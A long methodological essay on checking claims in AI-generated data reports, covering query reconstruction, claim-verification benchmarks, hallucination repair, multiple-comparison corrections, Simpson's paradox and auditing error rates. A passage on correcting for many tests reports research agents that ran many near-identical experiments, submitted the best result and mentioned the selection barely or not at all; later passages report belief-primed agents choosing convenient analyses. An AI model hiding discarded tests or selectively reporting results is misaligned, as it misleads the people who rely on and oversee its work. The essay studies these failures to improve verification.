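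The words "lifetime ban" don't appear in the data, so the wording alone doesn't identify the right query. AggChecker uses two further clues. The queries for most other claims in the article also filter by the length of the suspension, which makes the second query more likely. Its result also equals the number in the text, which is further evidence for it because most published claims are correct. The tool tries tens of thousands of queries for a typical article, then marks a claim as wrong if the most likely query's result doesn't round to the stated number.

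Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims in 53 articles, including newspaper stories and survey summaries. The articles all predate modern language models, and AggChecker revealed errors in about a third of them. Eight people also checked claims in six of the articles, either with AggChecker or by writing their own SQL. They worked about six times faster with AggChecker and chose one of its top five queries in 83% of cases. They found every error with AggChecker and 30% with SQL, but the six articles contained only three errors in total.

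Because AggChecker uses the stated number as a clue when choosing a query, it can overlook a wrong definition that produced the number. Suppose a report states that South sold 95 units in the fourth quarter. One candidate query includes cancelled orders and returns 95, while another excludes them and returns 86. AggChecker would probably choose the first query because its result matches the report, and then confirm the claim even if cancelled orders should have been excluded. The method is still good at finding typing errors and bad arithmetic.

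*CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) replaced the keyword matching with language models. Given a claim about two fatal accidents, the model wrote a query that simply returned the constant 2, so CEDAR replaces the number in the claim with an "x" before the model writes the query.

Difficult claims go to an agent, which can run several queries and is told after each one whether the result is close to the hidden number. To check a claim about how much wine Americans drink, the agent first searched for "United States" and found nothing. It then listed the countries in the table, changed the name to "USA" and got 84, which matched. The feedback helped here, but it also encourages the agent to stop at the first query that matches, so the query that returns 95 could again be chosen.

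Here are both systems' results on the AggChecker claims. Recall is the share of wrong claims that a system flagged, precision is the share of its flags that were justified, and F1 combines the two.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggChecker | 36.2% | 70.8% | 47.9% |
| CEDAR | 59.7% | 89.6% | 71.7% |

CEDAR found most of the errors for less than five cents per claim, but about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. It also marks a claim as correct if it can't produce any query that runs. That default is dangerous for generated reports. If a model invents the number of people who saw a campaign and the database has no column for that figure, the claim may pass.

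A report generator that stores the query behind each number doesn't have to guess the query for most claims. It can check the stored query against the definitions, then check the sentence against the result. Reconstructing queries is still useful for sentences without a stored query, such as those that an editor or another model added later.

### How reliably models verify claims in large databases

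A language model with access to the database can also verify claims by choosing its own queries. ClaimDB tests this with about 1,000 claims, a third of them supported, a third refuted and a third impossible to settle from the data. Theologitis and colleagues gave 30 models a tool for running SQL and allowed up to 20 calls per claim. The best model, GPT-5 mini, labelled 83% of the claims correctly, but 17 of the 30 scored below 55%. This table shows how much of each type five of the models recognised:

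| Model | Supported | Refuted | Confabulated | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% | 65.6% | 10.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 16.5% | 12.4% | 95.2% | 41.6% |

The three strongest models caught nearly all the refuted claims, but they also rejected 20% to 25% of the supported ones. In a real report, where most claims should be correct, this would produce many false alarms. If a report had 90 supported claims and 10 refuted ones, a checker with GPT-5 mini's rates would flag nine or ten of the refuted claims and about 22 of the supported ones, so roughly 70% of its flags would be wrong.

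ClaimDB probably exaggerates this problem for ordinary reports. Its claims come from fairly complex queries that sort, aggregate or combine data, often from several tables. A claim such as "Sales reached 226 in Q4" is much easier to check. Some disagreements may also come from wrong labels, because the labels rely on an existing collection of queries that contains errors.

Models also differed in how they treated claims that the data can't settle. GPT-4o mini nearly always labelled them supported or refuted, while GPT-4.1 nano called almost everything unsettled. Even GPT-5 mini gave a verdict on 22% of these claims. A confabulated claim that a checker marks as supported is worse than an unchecked one, because the reader has a reason to trust it.

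When the stronger models made errors, they mostly seem to have run valid queries that didn't settle the claim. Bad SQL syntax doesn't explain these errors, since GPT-5 mini's queries ran successfully 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99%, and failed queries were as common among correct verdicts as among wrong ones. A model that checks a report can therefore make the same kind of mistake as the model that wrote it.

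Theologitis and colleagues presented the benchmark in July 2026, but the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include many small ones. Current models would very likely do better. Still, an organisation that plans to use a model as a checker should first test it on claims from its own database, including some that the data can't confirm or refute.

### Choosing between a rewrite and a new query

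Once a check has flagged a claim, the best repair depends on which step failed:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| The sentence misstates a correct result | Rewrite the sentence from the result |
| The query measures the wrong thing | Correct and rerun the query, then update every sentence that uses it |
| The data can't settle the claim | Delete the claim or find more data |

Rewording "South grew faster" more carefully wouldn't help while the query still includes the cancelled orders, and rerunning every query because of one typing error would waste time and money.

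Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes an automatic way to choose, designed for agents that investigate faults in computer systems. A model judge sorts a report's claims into four groups: grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X), and complementary (K), meaning valid additional perspectives that don't conflict with the others. Each claim has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its type of evidence. A claim that rests on a tool's output has a weight at or near 1, and one that a model inferred has less. The score is then

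`S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)`

where each letter stands for the total weight of that group, and ρ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much contradictions count.

A report that scores at least 0.80 goes out unchanged. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the summary from the same evidence, which takes one extra model call. Below 0.65, the system revises its plan and repeats the affected investigations, which typically takes ten to a hundred times as much compute as a rewrite.

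The middle option is sensible, but a single score for the whole report can hide serious errors. For example, a report might have seven grounded claims of weight 1, one contradicted claim of weight 1, and two invented causes of weight 0.5 each. If ρ is 0.5, the score is 7 / (7 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.82, and the report goes out unchanged with three unsupported claims.

The weights can make this worse. For strict settings, Kamelhar suggests lowering the weight of inferences towards zero, so that a report has to rely on tool output. But the same weight applies to unsupported inferences. At a weight of zero, the two invented causes drop out of the formula and the score rises to 0.93.

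Kamelhar tested the method on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia text, so it's unclear whether these thresholds suit reports from databases. The score is also valid only if the tool's output is the right evidence. "South grew faster" would count as fully grounded because it matches its query result, even if the query was wrong. Deciding claim by claim, as in the table of repairs, avoids the averaging problem but still requires a separate check of the query.

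### Deleting or rewriting an unsupported claim

If a sentence is unsupported and no new query will help, a system can delete the claim or ask a model to rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these options on 916 responses that a detector had flagged. Of these, 578 were written from structured data, and the rest were summaries and answers to questions.

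A program split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a model estimated whether the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 50% went through three kinds of repair:

- deleting the claim
- replacing it with a passage from the source, or deleting it if no passage passed a second check
- rewriting it, with replacement and then deletion as fallbacks

Three model judges then read the repaired answers. The study counts an answer as hallucinatory if the judge marks at least one passage in it as unsupported. The table shows by how many percentage points each repair reduced the share of such answers:

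| | Deleting | Replacing | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Judged by Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Judged by Gemma-2-27B | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Share of claims kept | 62% | 72% | 79% |

The order of the repairs is much better established than the size of any gain. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the measured benefit of rewriting ranged from 28 points to less than 2. Gemma labelled almost every answer as hallucinatory, including nearly all of those in which human annotators had found no errors, so its labels could hardly show an improvement. The count also hides partial progress, because an answer with one remaining error counts the same as an answer with five.

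Deletion has an advantage on this measure because deleting everything would leave no unsupported claims. It kept only 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting, and some of what it removed was correct. One answer stated that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

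Replacement sometimes produced nonsense. In one text about a restaurant, a claim about its atmosphere became a sentence about its confusing menu, and Mulakkayala and colleagues still counted that sentence as retained text. They didn't measure whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers, out of 916, in which human annotators had found no unsupported content. The model that selected claims for repair caught 86% of the claims containing text that annotators had marked as unsupported, but only 40% of the claims it selected contained such text. Automatic repair with that many false alarms could easily make a mostly correct report worse.

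When a sentence in a data report misstates the result of a correct query, software can insert the right value without deleting the claim or asking a model to rewrite it. With this approach, which the study didn't test, software needs to delete only the words that have no evidence. If the query returned 13%, "Total sales rose 18% because the spring campaign worked" would become "Total sales rose 13%".

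## Test whether a correctly computed pattern supports the claim

A report can accurately state a correct query result and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose customers return 6% of the orders packed on Tuesdays and 4% of the others, and the report concludes that the Tuesday team packs badly. Both percentages may be right, but the gap may be due to chance, Tuesday's orders may include more fragile goods, or a driver who works only that day may be at fault. Recomputing the percentages would not reveal any of this, so such conclusions need other checks.

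### Patterns that arise by chance

If a program compares enough columns, some will seem related by chance. The usual test of a single pattern is its p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if nothing real were behind it. A common rule accepts a pattern when p is below 0.05, which lets through 5% of the patterns that aren't real.

Suppose a system tests 200 candidate patterns, of which 20 are real. Its tests have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of the real patterns.

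| | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20 | 16 |
| Not real | 180 | 9 |

Of the report's 25 findings, 9 (36%) are false. The 5% applies to the 180 patterns that aren't real, so a reader can learn little from it about those findings.

People make the same mistake when they look through charts. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues pointed out in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) that interactive tools let a user test many hypotheses with a few clicks. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues used synthetic data, so they knew which patterns were real, and found that over 60% of the insights users reported were false. An agent can look at far more comparisons than a person in the same time.

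The false share also rises when an agent misses real patterns. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted known effects in public tables and asked six recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them with Python. The models correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about data quality, but only 41.9% of those about how a column affects the outcome. This accuracy differs somewhat from statistical power, because each question specified the kind of effect to look for. But if power in the example fell to 42%, the report would contain about 8 real findings and 9 false ones.

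Precomputed statistics, such as summaries and fitted effects, raised the 41.9% to 68.0%. This is another reason to run a broad analysis before the model starts writing.

### Correcting for the number of tests

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It has four steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable share, for example 5%.
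2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give each one its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the chosen share.
4. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit. Accept that pattern and every pattern with a smaller p-value.

With five tests, it could look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
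| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The plain 0.05 rule would also have accepted the fourth pattern. In the example with 200 candidates, the correction would accept less than one false pattern on average, but it would miss about half of the 16 real ones if they are all equally strong. A limit of 10% would give about 10 real findings and one false one, which may suit a report that only suggests where to look next better.

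The correction works only if the system counts every test it ran, including those it discarded. Agents don't always disclose discarded tests. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluators removed this kind of selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Taking the count from a log kept by software would be safer than relying on the agent's account.

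The alternative is to hold back some data, look for patterns in the rest, and test only the promising ones on the held-back part. If the held-back part in the example were as large as the data used for the first test, a second test would confirm about 13 of the 16 real patterns and, on average, less than one of the 9 false ones. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for all the comparisons a user made, including those that led to no insight, worked about as well as testing on a separate validation dataset.

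Splitting one table in two leaves less data for each test, so small companies may prefer the correction. For a monthly report, it is easier to use next month's data as the held-back part. But held-back rows can't reveal an error that affects the whole table. If the sales data include cancelled orders, for example, both halves will include them.

ComInsight, which runs SQL templates on every sensible combination of columns, does part of this testing. It keeps a correlation if its strength is above 0.6 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) and p is below 0.05, and a trend if p is below 0.05. It keeps a group if its value differs from the overall average by more than two standard errors. Lin and colleagues mention a correction for multiple comparisons only for this last rule.

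The correlation rule is more likely to accept chance correlations when the series are short. Twenty unrelated measures form 190 pairs. With 12 monthly values per measure, about seven of those pairs would pass the rule by chance, but with 50 values almost none would.

ComInsight keeps every maximum and minimum without testing them. Some region always has the highest return rate, even if the differences are random, and it is often a small region because a few orders can change its rate a lot. The data support a sentence that names the region, but calling it a problem requires a test.

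### Testing one claim in several ways

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an agent system called POPPER that takes a single hypothesis and tries to refute it. It works as follows:

1. A design agent proposes a test of something that should be true if the hypothesis is true. It sees the column names and descriptions but none of the values, so it can't pick a test because the result looks good.
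2. A model judge rejects tests that have little to do with the hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, and returns a p-value.
4. A program turns the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches 10, POPPER accepts the hypothesis, with at most a 10% chance of accepting a false one. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a set maximum.

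An agent that repeated tests until one had a p-value below 0.05 would eventually get such a result for almost any hypothesis. Multiplying e-values avoids this because weak results shrink the product.

One published example tests whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune protein. Its figures fit the formula e = 1/(2√p). The first test had a p-value of 1.0, so the product of the e-values started at 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, or an e-value of 5.3, which raised the product to 2.67. The third test returned no result, which seems to have halved the product. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, well above 10.

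To measure errors, Huang and colleagues took hypotheses from published research and created false ones by shuffling the columns of the data. All the systems below used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except the one marked o1:

| System | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the analysis code | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| Model writes the analysis code (o1) | 24.8% | 41.9% |
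| POPPER with a classic way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance judge | 13.4% | 61.0% |
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% |

The reasoning model o1 accepted more false hypotheses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both simply wrote code, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make up for a missing procedure. How well the procedure works also depends on the model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in a set of gene data. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 35.9% of cases, while hallucination, which the paper counts separately, accounted for 0.8%.

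The 10% limit applies to each hypothesis separately. If a report generator tested all 200 candidates with POPPER, about 18 of the 180 false ones could pass. Huang and colleagues don't control the overall share of passing hypotheses that are false, which they leave to future work.

Shuffled data can also show whether an ordinary agent responds to the data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex yes-or-no research questions on 11 datasets. For each dataset, the agent gave 100 answers using the real data and 100 using data with every column shuffled, each on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The runs also differed in details that shouldn't matter, such as column names or a hint about the expected answer.

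They trusted a "yes" only if the answers averaged clearly above 50 and overlapped little with those from shuffled data. Five datasets passed. In five others, the agent mostly answered no. In the last, on student–teacher ratios, the average was 55.8, but the overlap was too large.

All 11 datasets, including the six that failed a check, had at least one run that gave an affirmative answer. A report based on a single run could therefore have made any of these claims. When the agent found a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking the agent how stable its conclusion was didn't help much, because its estimates were only weakly related to what happened in other runs.

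### Short trends and convenient starting dates

Four quarterly figures that vary at random have a 1 in 24 chance of rising every time. In a company with 20 product lines, at least one is more likely than not to show three straight rises by luck. Seasons can also produce such a run. Toy sales usually rise towards December, so a fair comparison uses the same quarter of the previous year, which a table with four quarters doesn't contain.

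ComInsight has little protection against this. To find changes of direction, it splits a series into stretches and accepts any stretch of at least three time points. It then ranks each change by the difference in slope, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

The starting date matters as much as the number of points. All of these sentences agree with the sales table of the two regions:

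| Growth up to Q4 | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Since Q1 | 9% | 19% |
| Since Q2 | 4% | 8% |
| Since Q3 | 10% | −2% |

A writer can favor North by starting in the third quarter or South by starting in the first, and cite a correct query either way. A system can guard against this by fixing the period before it has the results, or by computing the growth from every reasonable starting quarter and reporting whether the conclusion changes.

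Agents make such choices in line with what they already believe. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked Claude-based agents whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents all had the same survey data and an instruction to analyse it rigorously, and differed only in a short paragraph that gave each one a belief for or against immigration. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

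Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration increases support, while those with the opposite belief tended to report that it reduces support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes.

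Much of the difference came from how the analyses counted immigrants, a choice that can look harmless. Analyses that counted all immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that counted new arrivals more often gave positive ones. The agents also tried more of the analyses that suited their belief, and favoured those that suited it best when choosing what to report.

Reviewing the finished analyses hardly helped. Across four research questions, a model reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and most human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. Asking a report generator to "show why the campaign worked" may have the same effect, though the study didn't test such requests.

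Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to measure how unusual a reported result is. It is twice the share of reasonable analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. One human team reported a highly significant negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, so very few other analyses gave a result that extreme. Miao and colleagues used agents with varied beliefs to build the comparison set, which cost about $100. A high m-value doesn't prove a claim, because most of the analyses may share the same flaw.

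### When a system looks for evidence for its own thesis

DataSTORM also gives its agents a belief, because it forms a thesis partway through its research and uses it to choose later questions. To see whether this biased the reports, Liu and colleagues had a model judge compare the evidence gathered after that point with the initial thesis:

| Relation to the initial thesis | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
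| Supports it | 267 | 78% |
| Qualifies it | 59 | 17% |
| Refutes it | 3 | 1% |
| Mixed | 13 | 4% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that 75 of the 342 items, or 22%, were not purely supportive. Of 40 revisions to the system's theses, 34 made the thesis more specific and 3 changed its direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that revision helps to reduce confirmation bias. A high level of support may not indicate bias, because DataSTORM forms its thesis from evidence it has already collected, and a good thesis should hold up under further questions.

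DataSTORM may have found only three contradictions in 342 items because it didn't search hard for them. Its questions came from the thesis, and the tally covers only evidence that reached the final report. The system keeps a limited number of findings and replaces weaker ones, so it may have dropped contrary results earlier. Many of the supporting items may also repeat one another. If a thesis rests on a rise in violence in one region, ten queries about that rise will all seem to confirm it.

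The tally fits both readings. A stronger test would start DataSTORM with the opposite thesis on the same topic and count the support again. If that thesis also got 78% support, the figure would reflect the search more than the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system's question generator inherits selection and framing biases from its language model.

### Totals that move against their parts

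A total can fall while every part of it improves. Suppose a delivery company sorts its orders into easy and hard ones and counts how many arrive on time:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Easy orders | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Hard orders | 50 of 100 (50%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All orders | 950 of 1,100 (86%) | 730 of 1,100 (66%) |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The company got better at both kinds of order, but hard orders grew from 9% of the total to 82%. With last year's mix of orders, 92% would have been on time at this year's rates.

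The query therefore supports the claim "On-time delivery fell from 86% to 66%", and customers did wait longer. A report based on the same query might well include the claim "The drivers have become less reliable", which the query doesn't support.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) gives the example of a job programme whose participants earn less than other people. The programme may still help them, if people with low earnings are more likely to join. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) notes a milder version, in which two measures can be unrelated within every group but appear related when the groups are combined.

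The split figures aren't always the right ones. If the company closed a warehouse and the longer routes turned easy orders into hard ones, the change in mix is part of the harm the closure did, and comparing hard orders with hard orders would hide it. The table can't show which case applies, so someone who knows the business has to decide.

*CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, requires a model to withhold any claim about direction when an overall pattern reverses within groups. In a report, it seems more useful to show both results and explain how the mix of groups changed.

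Software can find many of these reversals by recomputing each headline comparison within the main categories. ComInsight gives extra weight to a local trend that runs against the overall one, which makes a model more likely to write about the two together. Choosing the categories in advance would help, because a system that tries every split will find some reversals by chance. No query can find a reversal if the table lacks the column that explains it.

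### Causes inferred from correlation

A report can give the wrong explanation for a strong correlation even when the correlation passes every test for chance. POPPER's experiments don't cover this problem, because shuffling the columns removes every relationship, including those that come from a shared cause.

An improvement may also follow an action without being caused by it. If a company sends trainers to the ten shops that did worst in March, most of those shops will probably do better in April even if the training is useless, because a very bad month is usually partly bad luck.

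Models can identify these problems but rarely mention them when someone wants advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on six cases in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in 7% to 18%. When the practical prompts asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

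This is worrying because most data reports are practical documents. Asking the model to reconsider its judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored caution 71% to 100% of the time. But no causal claim was justified in any of the six cases, so a model that added the same warning to everything would have scored perfectly. CausalT5k is a better test of judgement because it includes cases where the right answer is to accept the causal claim, for example after a randomised experiment.

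Before ComInsight asserts a cause, it requires the data to pass a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another. To test whether hiring affects orders, a program first forecasts each month's orders from the orders of earlier months. It then repeats the forecast with the hiring figures of earlier months added. If the forecast improves by more than chance would explain, the test is positive.

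A positive result shows that hiring helps predict later orders, but not that hiring more people would bring in more orders. A company that hires packers in October because it expects a busy November will probably get a positive result, even though the packers attract no customers. A third factor that affects hiring first and orders later can also produce a positive result. The test can also miss a real cause that acts within the same month.

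The test also requires a long series. The four quarters in the sales table give only three pairs of consecutive quarters, and even the simplest version of the test involves estimating three numbers from them, so the forecast would fit perfectly whatever the data.

ComInsight also asks a language model for two scores between 0 and 1: how plausible the mechanism is, and how great the risk of a hidden common cause. It combines these with the correlation r and its p-value:

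`weight = |r| × (1 − p) × mechanism × (1 − risk)`

The system keeps a causal link if its weight is above 0.6. With a correlation of 0.9, a p-value of 0.01 and a mechanism score of 0.9, a risk of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.64, so the system keeps the link. Raising the risk to 0.3 lowers the weight to 0.56, and the system drops the link. A small difference in a model's guess can therefore determine whether the report names a cause.

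No data supports the guess, and a language model can generate a plausible mechanism for almost any pair of business measures. Chance findings are also a problem, because ten unrelated measures form 90 ordered pairs, and four or five of these would pass the Granger test at 0.05.

Lin and colleagues treat the causal findings as hypotheses, and a report should label them that way. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) takes the stricter position that agents may inspect data and explain methods but should not supply causal links or conclusions. Those should come from formal algorithms, stated assumptions and expert decisions. This seems right for any claim that someone will use to decide how to spend money.

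Whether data can support a claim about cause usually depends on how the company introduced the change. If it had run the spring campaign in a random half of South's towns, a query could compare the two halves, and clearly higher sales in the campaign towns would support the claim that the campaign raised sales. If it ran the campaign everywhere at once, the sales table can show only how much South grew afterwards.

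## Measure the rate of unsupported claims

A company that adds checks to its report generator needs to know whether they reduce errors. To find out, someone has to count the unsupported claims in a sample of reports, using the same rules before and after each change. Just reading a few reports won't show this, because wrong figures look the same as correct ones.

### Labelling claims by hand

A well-documented method for counting errors by hand comes from basketball. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three people mark every error in 21 game summaries that neural models had written. The summaries averaged 289 words. For each error, the annotators highlighted the wrong words, chose a type and wrote a correction, and the majority label counted. They found 418 errors, or about 20 per summary:

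| Type of error | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | A first-half score of 59 instead of 46 |
| Name | 105 | The wrong arena |
| Word | 80 | "Out-scored", for the team with fewer points |
| Context | 19 | Wording that puts a player on the wrong team |
| Not checkable | 6 | A player's average at one point in the season |
| Other | 3 | |
| No majority for any type | 21 | |

At least a quarter of these errors were neither wrong numbers nor wrong names. A measure that checks only digits, such as the numerical score in T2R-bench, would miss them.

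Only four of the 18 people who tried the qualifying test found the required 70% of its known errors, and three of those four did the annotation. Even so, for 103 of the 397 errors with a majority label, one of the three had marked nothing, and Thomson and Reiter think that most of these were real errors that the person had missed. An audit with a single annotator will therefore tend to report too few errors.

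Two features of the method need to change for data reports. First, it counts a statement as an error only if it is untrue in the real world. If a model invents a team's next opponent and happens to be right, the method counts no error. Thomson and Reiter believe this suits what users want, but in a data report the claim is still confabulated even if it is true. Second, the method counts errors but not claims, so it can't give the share of claims that are wrong.

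An audit of data reports could work as follows:

1. Choose reports at random, and save the data, queries and results behind each one.
2. Split the reports into claims before anyone judges them, and record how many claims each report makes.
3. Draw a random sample of claims, including trends and causes as well as numbers.
4. Have two people label each claim as supported, refuted or confabulated, without seeing each other's labels.
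5. For every claim with a query, have them also label faithfulness and query correctness separately.
6. Calculate how often the two agreed, and have a third person settle the disagreements.
7. Publish the share of unsupported claims with its margin of error, the agreement, and the number of claims per report.

Splitting the text into claims first prevents arguments about how many errors a sentence contains. Suppose a summary credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators to choose the option that needed fewer corrections, which here gives one error. Counting by claims gives two, but either rule works if every annotator follows it.

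The separate labels in step 5 matter because a claim has to match its cited result, and that result has to come from a correct query. When Liu and colleagues audited 50 claims from DataSTORM, 43 matched the cited result and 47 came from a correct query. Between 40 and 43 claims must have passed both tests, and a table counting the claims with each combination of labels would give the exact number.

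Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when most claims are supported. Imagine that two people each label 90 of 100 claims as supported, and that they agree on 90 claims. Even if they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

`kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The low value is appropriate because the two annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 claims that either considered unsupported. Thomson and Reiter's annotators reached 0.79 on the type of error, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people.

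The error rate should be published with the number of claims per report, because the error rate alone favors vague writing. A report with 27 supported claims out of 30 has an error rate of 10%. One that makes eight safe claims, such as "sales varied over the year", has a rate of zero but gives the reader much less information. GPT-4's error rate benefited from such vagueness in the Satyrn test when it wrote reports without any data.

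### How many claims to check

Fifty claims give only a rough estimate. If 43 of 50 are correct, the share is 86%, but another sample from the same system could easily give 80% or 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the margin of error. With a share p, a sample of n claims, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

`(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

For 43 of 50 claims, this gives a range of about 74% to 93%. The same share would give 81% to 90% in a sample of 200 claims and 84% to 88% in a sample of 1,000. A company that audits 50 claims before a change and 50 after it could therefore miss a real improvement of several percentage points.

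The formula assumes that the claims are independent. DataSTORM's 50 claims came from 18 reports, and claims in the same report may share a query or a definition, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

Even if a sample of n claims contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n. For example, DataSTORM's 47 queries were all correct once the three doubtful cases are excluded, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

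A rate per claim also makes a whole report sound safer than it is. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 claims in a report are correct is 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

| Correct claims | Average errors in 30 claims | Reports without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 4.2 | 1% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

In practice, errors cluster because one wrong query can cause errors in several sentences. For the same error rate per claim, clustering means that more reports have no errors, but the rest have more errors on average. Auditors can measure this clustering directly by labeling every claim in some of the reports.

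Thomson and Reiter suggest that a published sports story should average less than one error, and preferably 0.1. For reports that support medical decisions, they suggest less than 0.001. In a report with 30 claims, an average of 0.1 errors means one wrong claim in 300. An auditor would have to check about 900 claims and find no errors to show that a system is that accurate. Thomson and Reiter paid roughly $30 per 300-word story for checking, and few companies will do this by hand for every new version at that price, so automatic measures are attractive.

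### Programs that test each statement

*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write the checking programs. In its test, STAT-TO-TEXT, a model reads a table and writes 20 statements with words like "all", "most" and "no", such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". The same model then writes a short Python function to check each statement. For this step, it sees the column names but none of the values, so it can't fit the function to the answer. Each function runs on the table and returns true or false.

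To test the checkers, the researchers labelled the statements for 30 tables per model by hand, which comes to 2,400 statements:

| Model | True, according to its checker | True, according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Overall, the checkers agreed with people on 91.2% of the statements. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that a checker had rejected. Some functions treated "most" as "all", and some rejected "X or Y" because only one of the two was true. In at least eight cases, the function reported finding no violations but still returned "false".

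Eida and colleagues conclude that the measured accuracy is a conservative lower bound. That seems right on average, but the measured error rate can be quite far off even when agreement is high. For GPT-OSS 120B, the percentages imply that the checker rejected 34 of 600 statements, 14 of which were true, and missed only one of the 21 false ones. The measured error rate was therefore 5.7% when the real one was 3.5%, although the checker's verdicts matched people's 97.5% of the time.

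Checker programs are probably the best automatic measure for claims about totals, rankings and shares, but the test was easy in some ways. GPT-5.5 invented the tables, which had 15 rows and tidy columns. In a real database, a model that misunderstands a column may make the same mistake in both the claim and its checker. Having a different model write the checker would reduce this risk.

Failed runs can also distort the result. The pipeline dropped any table on which a model got stuck or wrote a checker that didn't run, so only 78 of the 100 tables were left for GPT-OSS 20B. If runs failed more often on difficult tables, dropping those tables would make the model look better than it is. An audit should publish the number of failures alongside the score.

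A program also has nothing to run for a claim about the spring campaign, because no column records it.

### Matching numbers to sources

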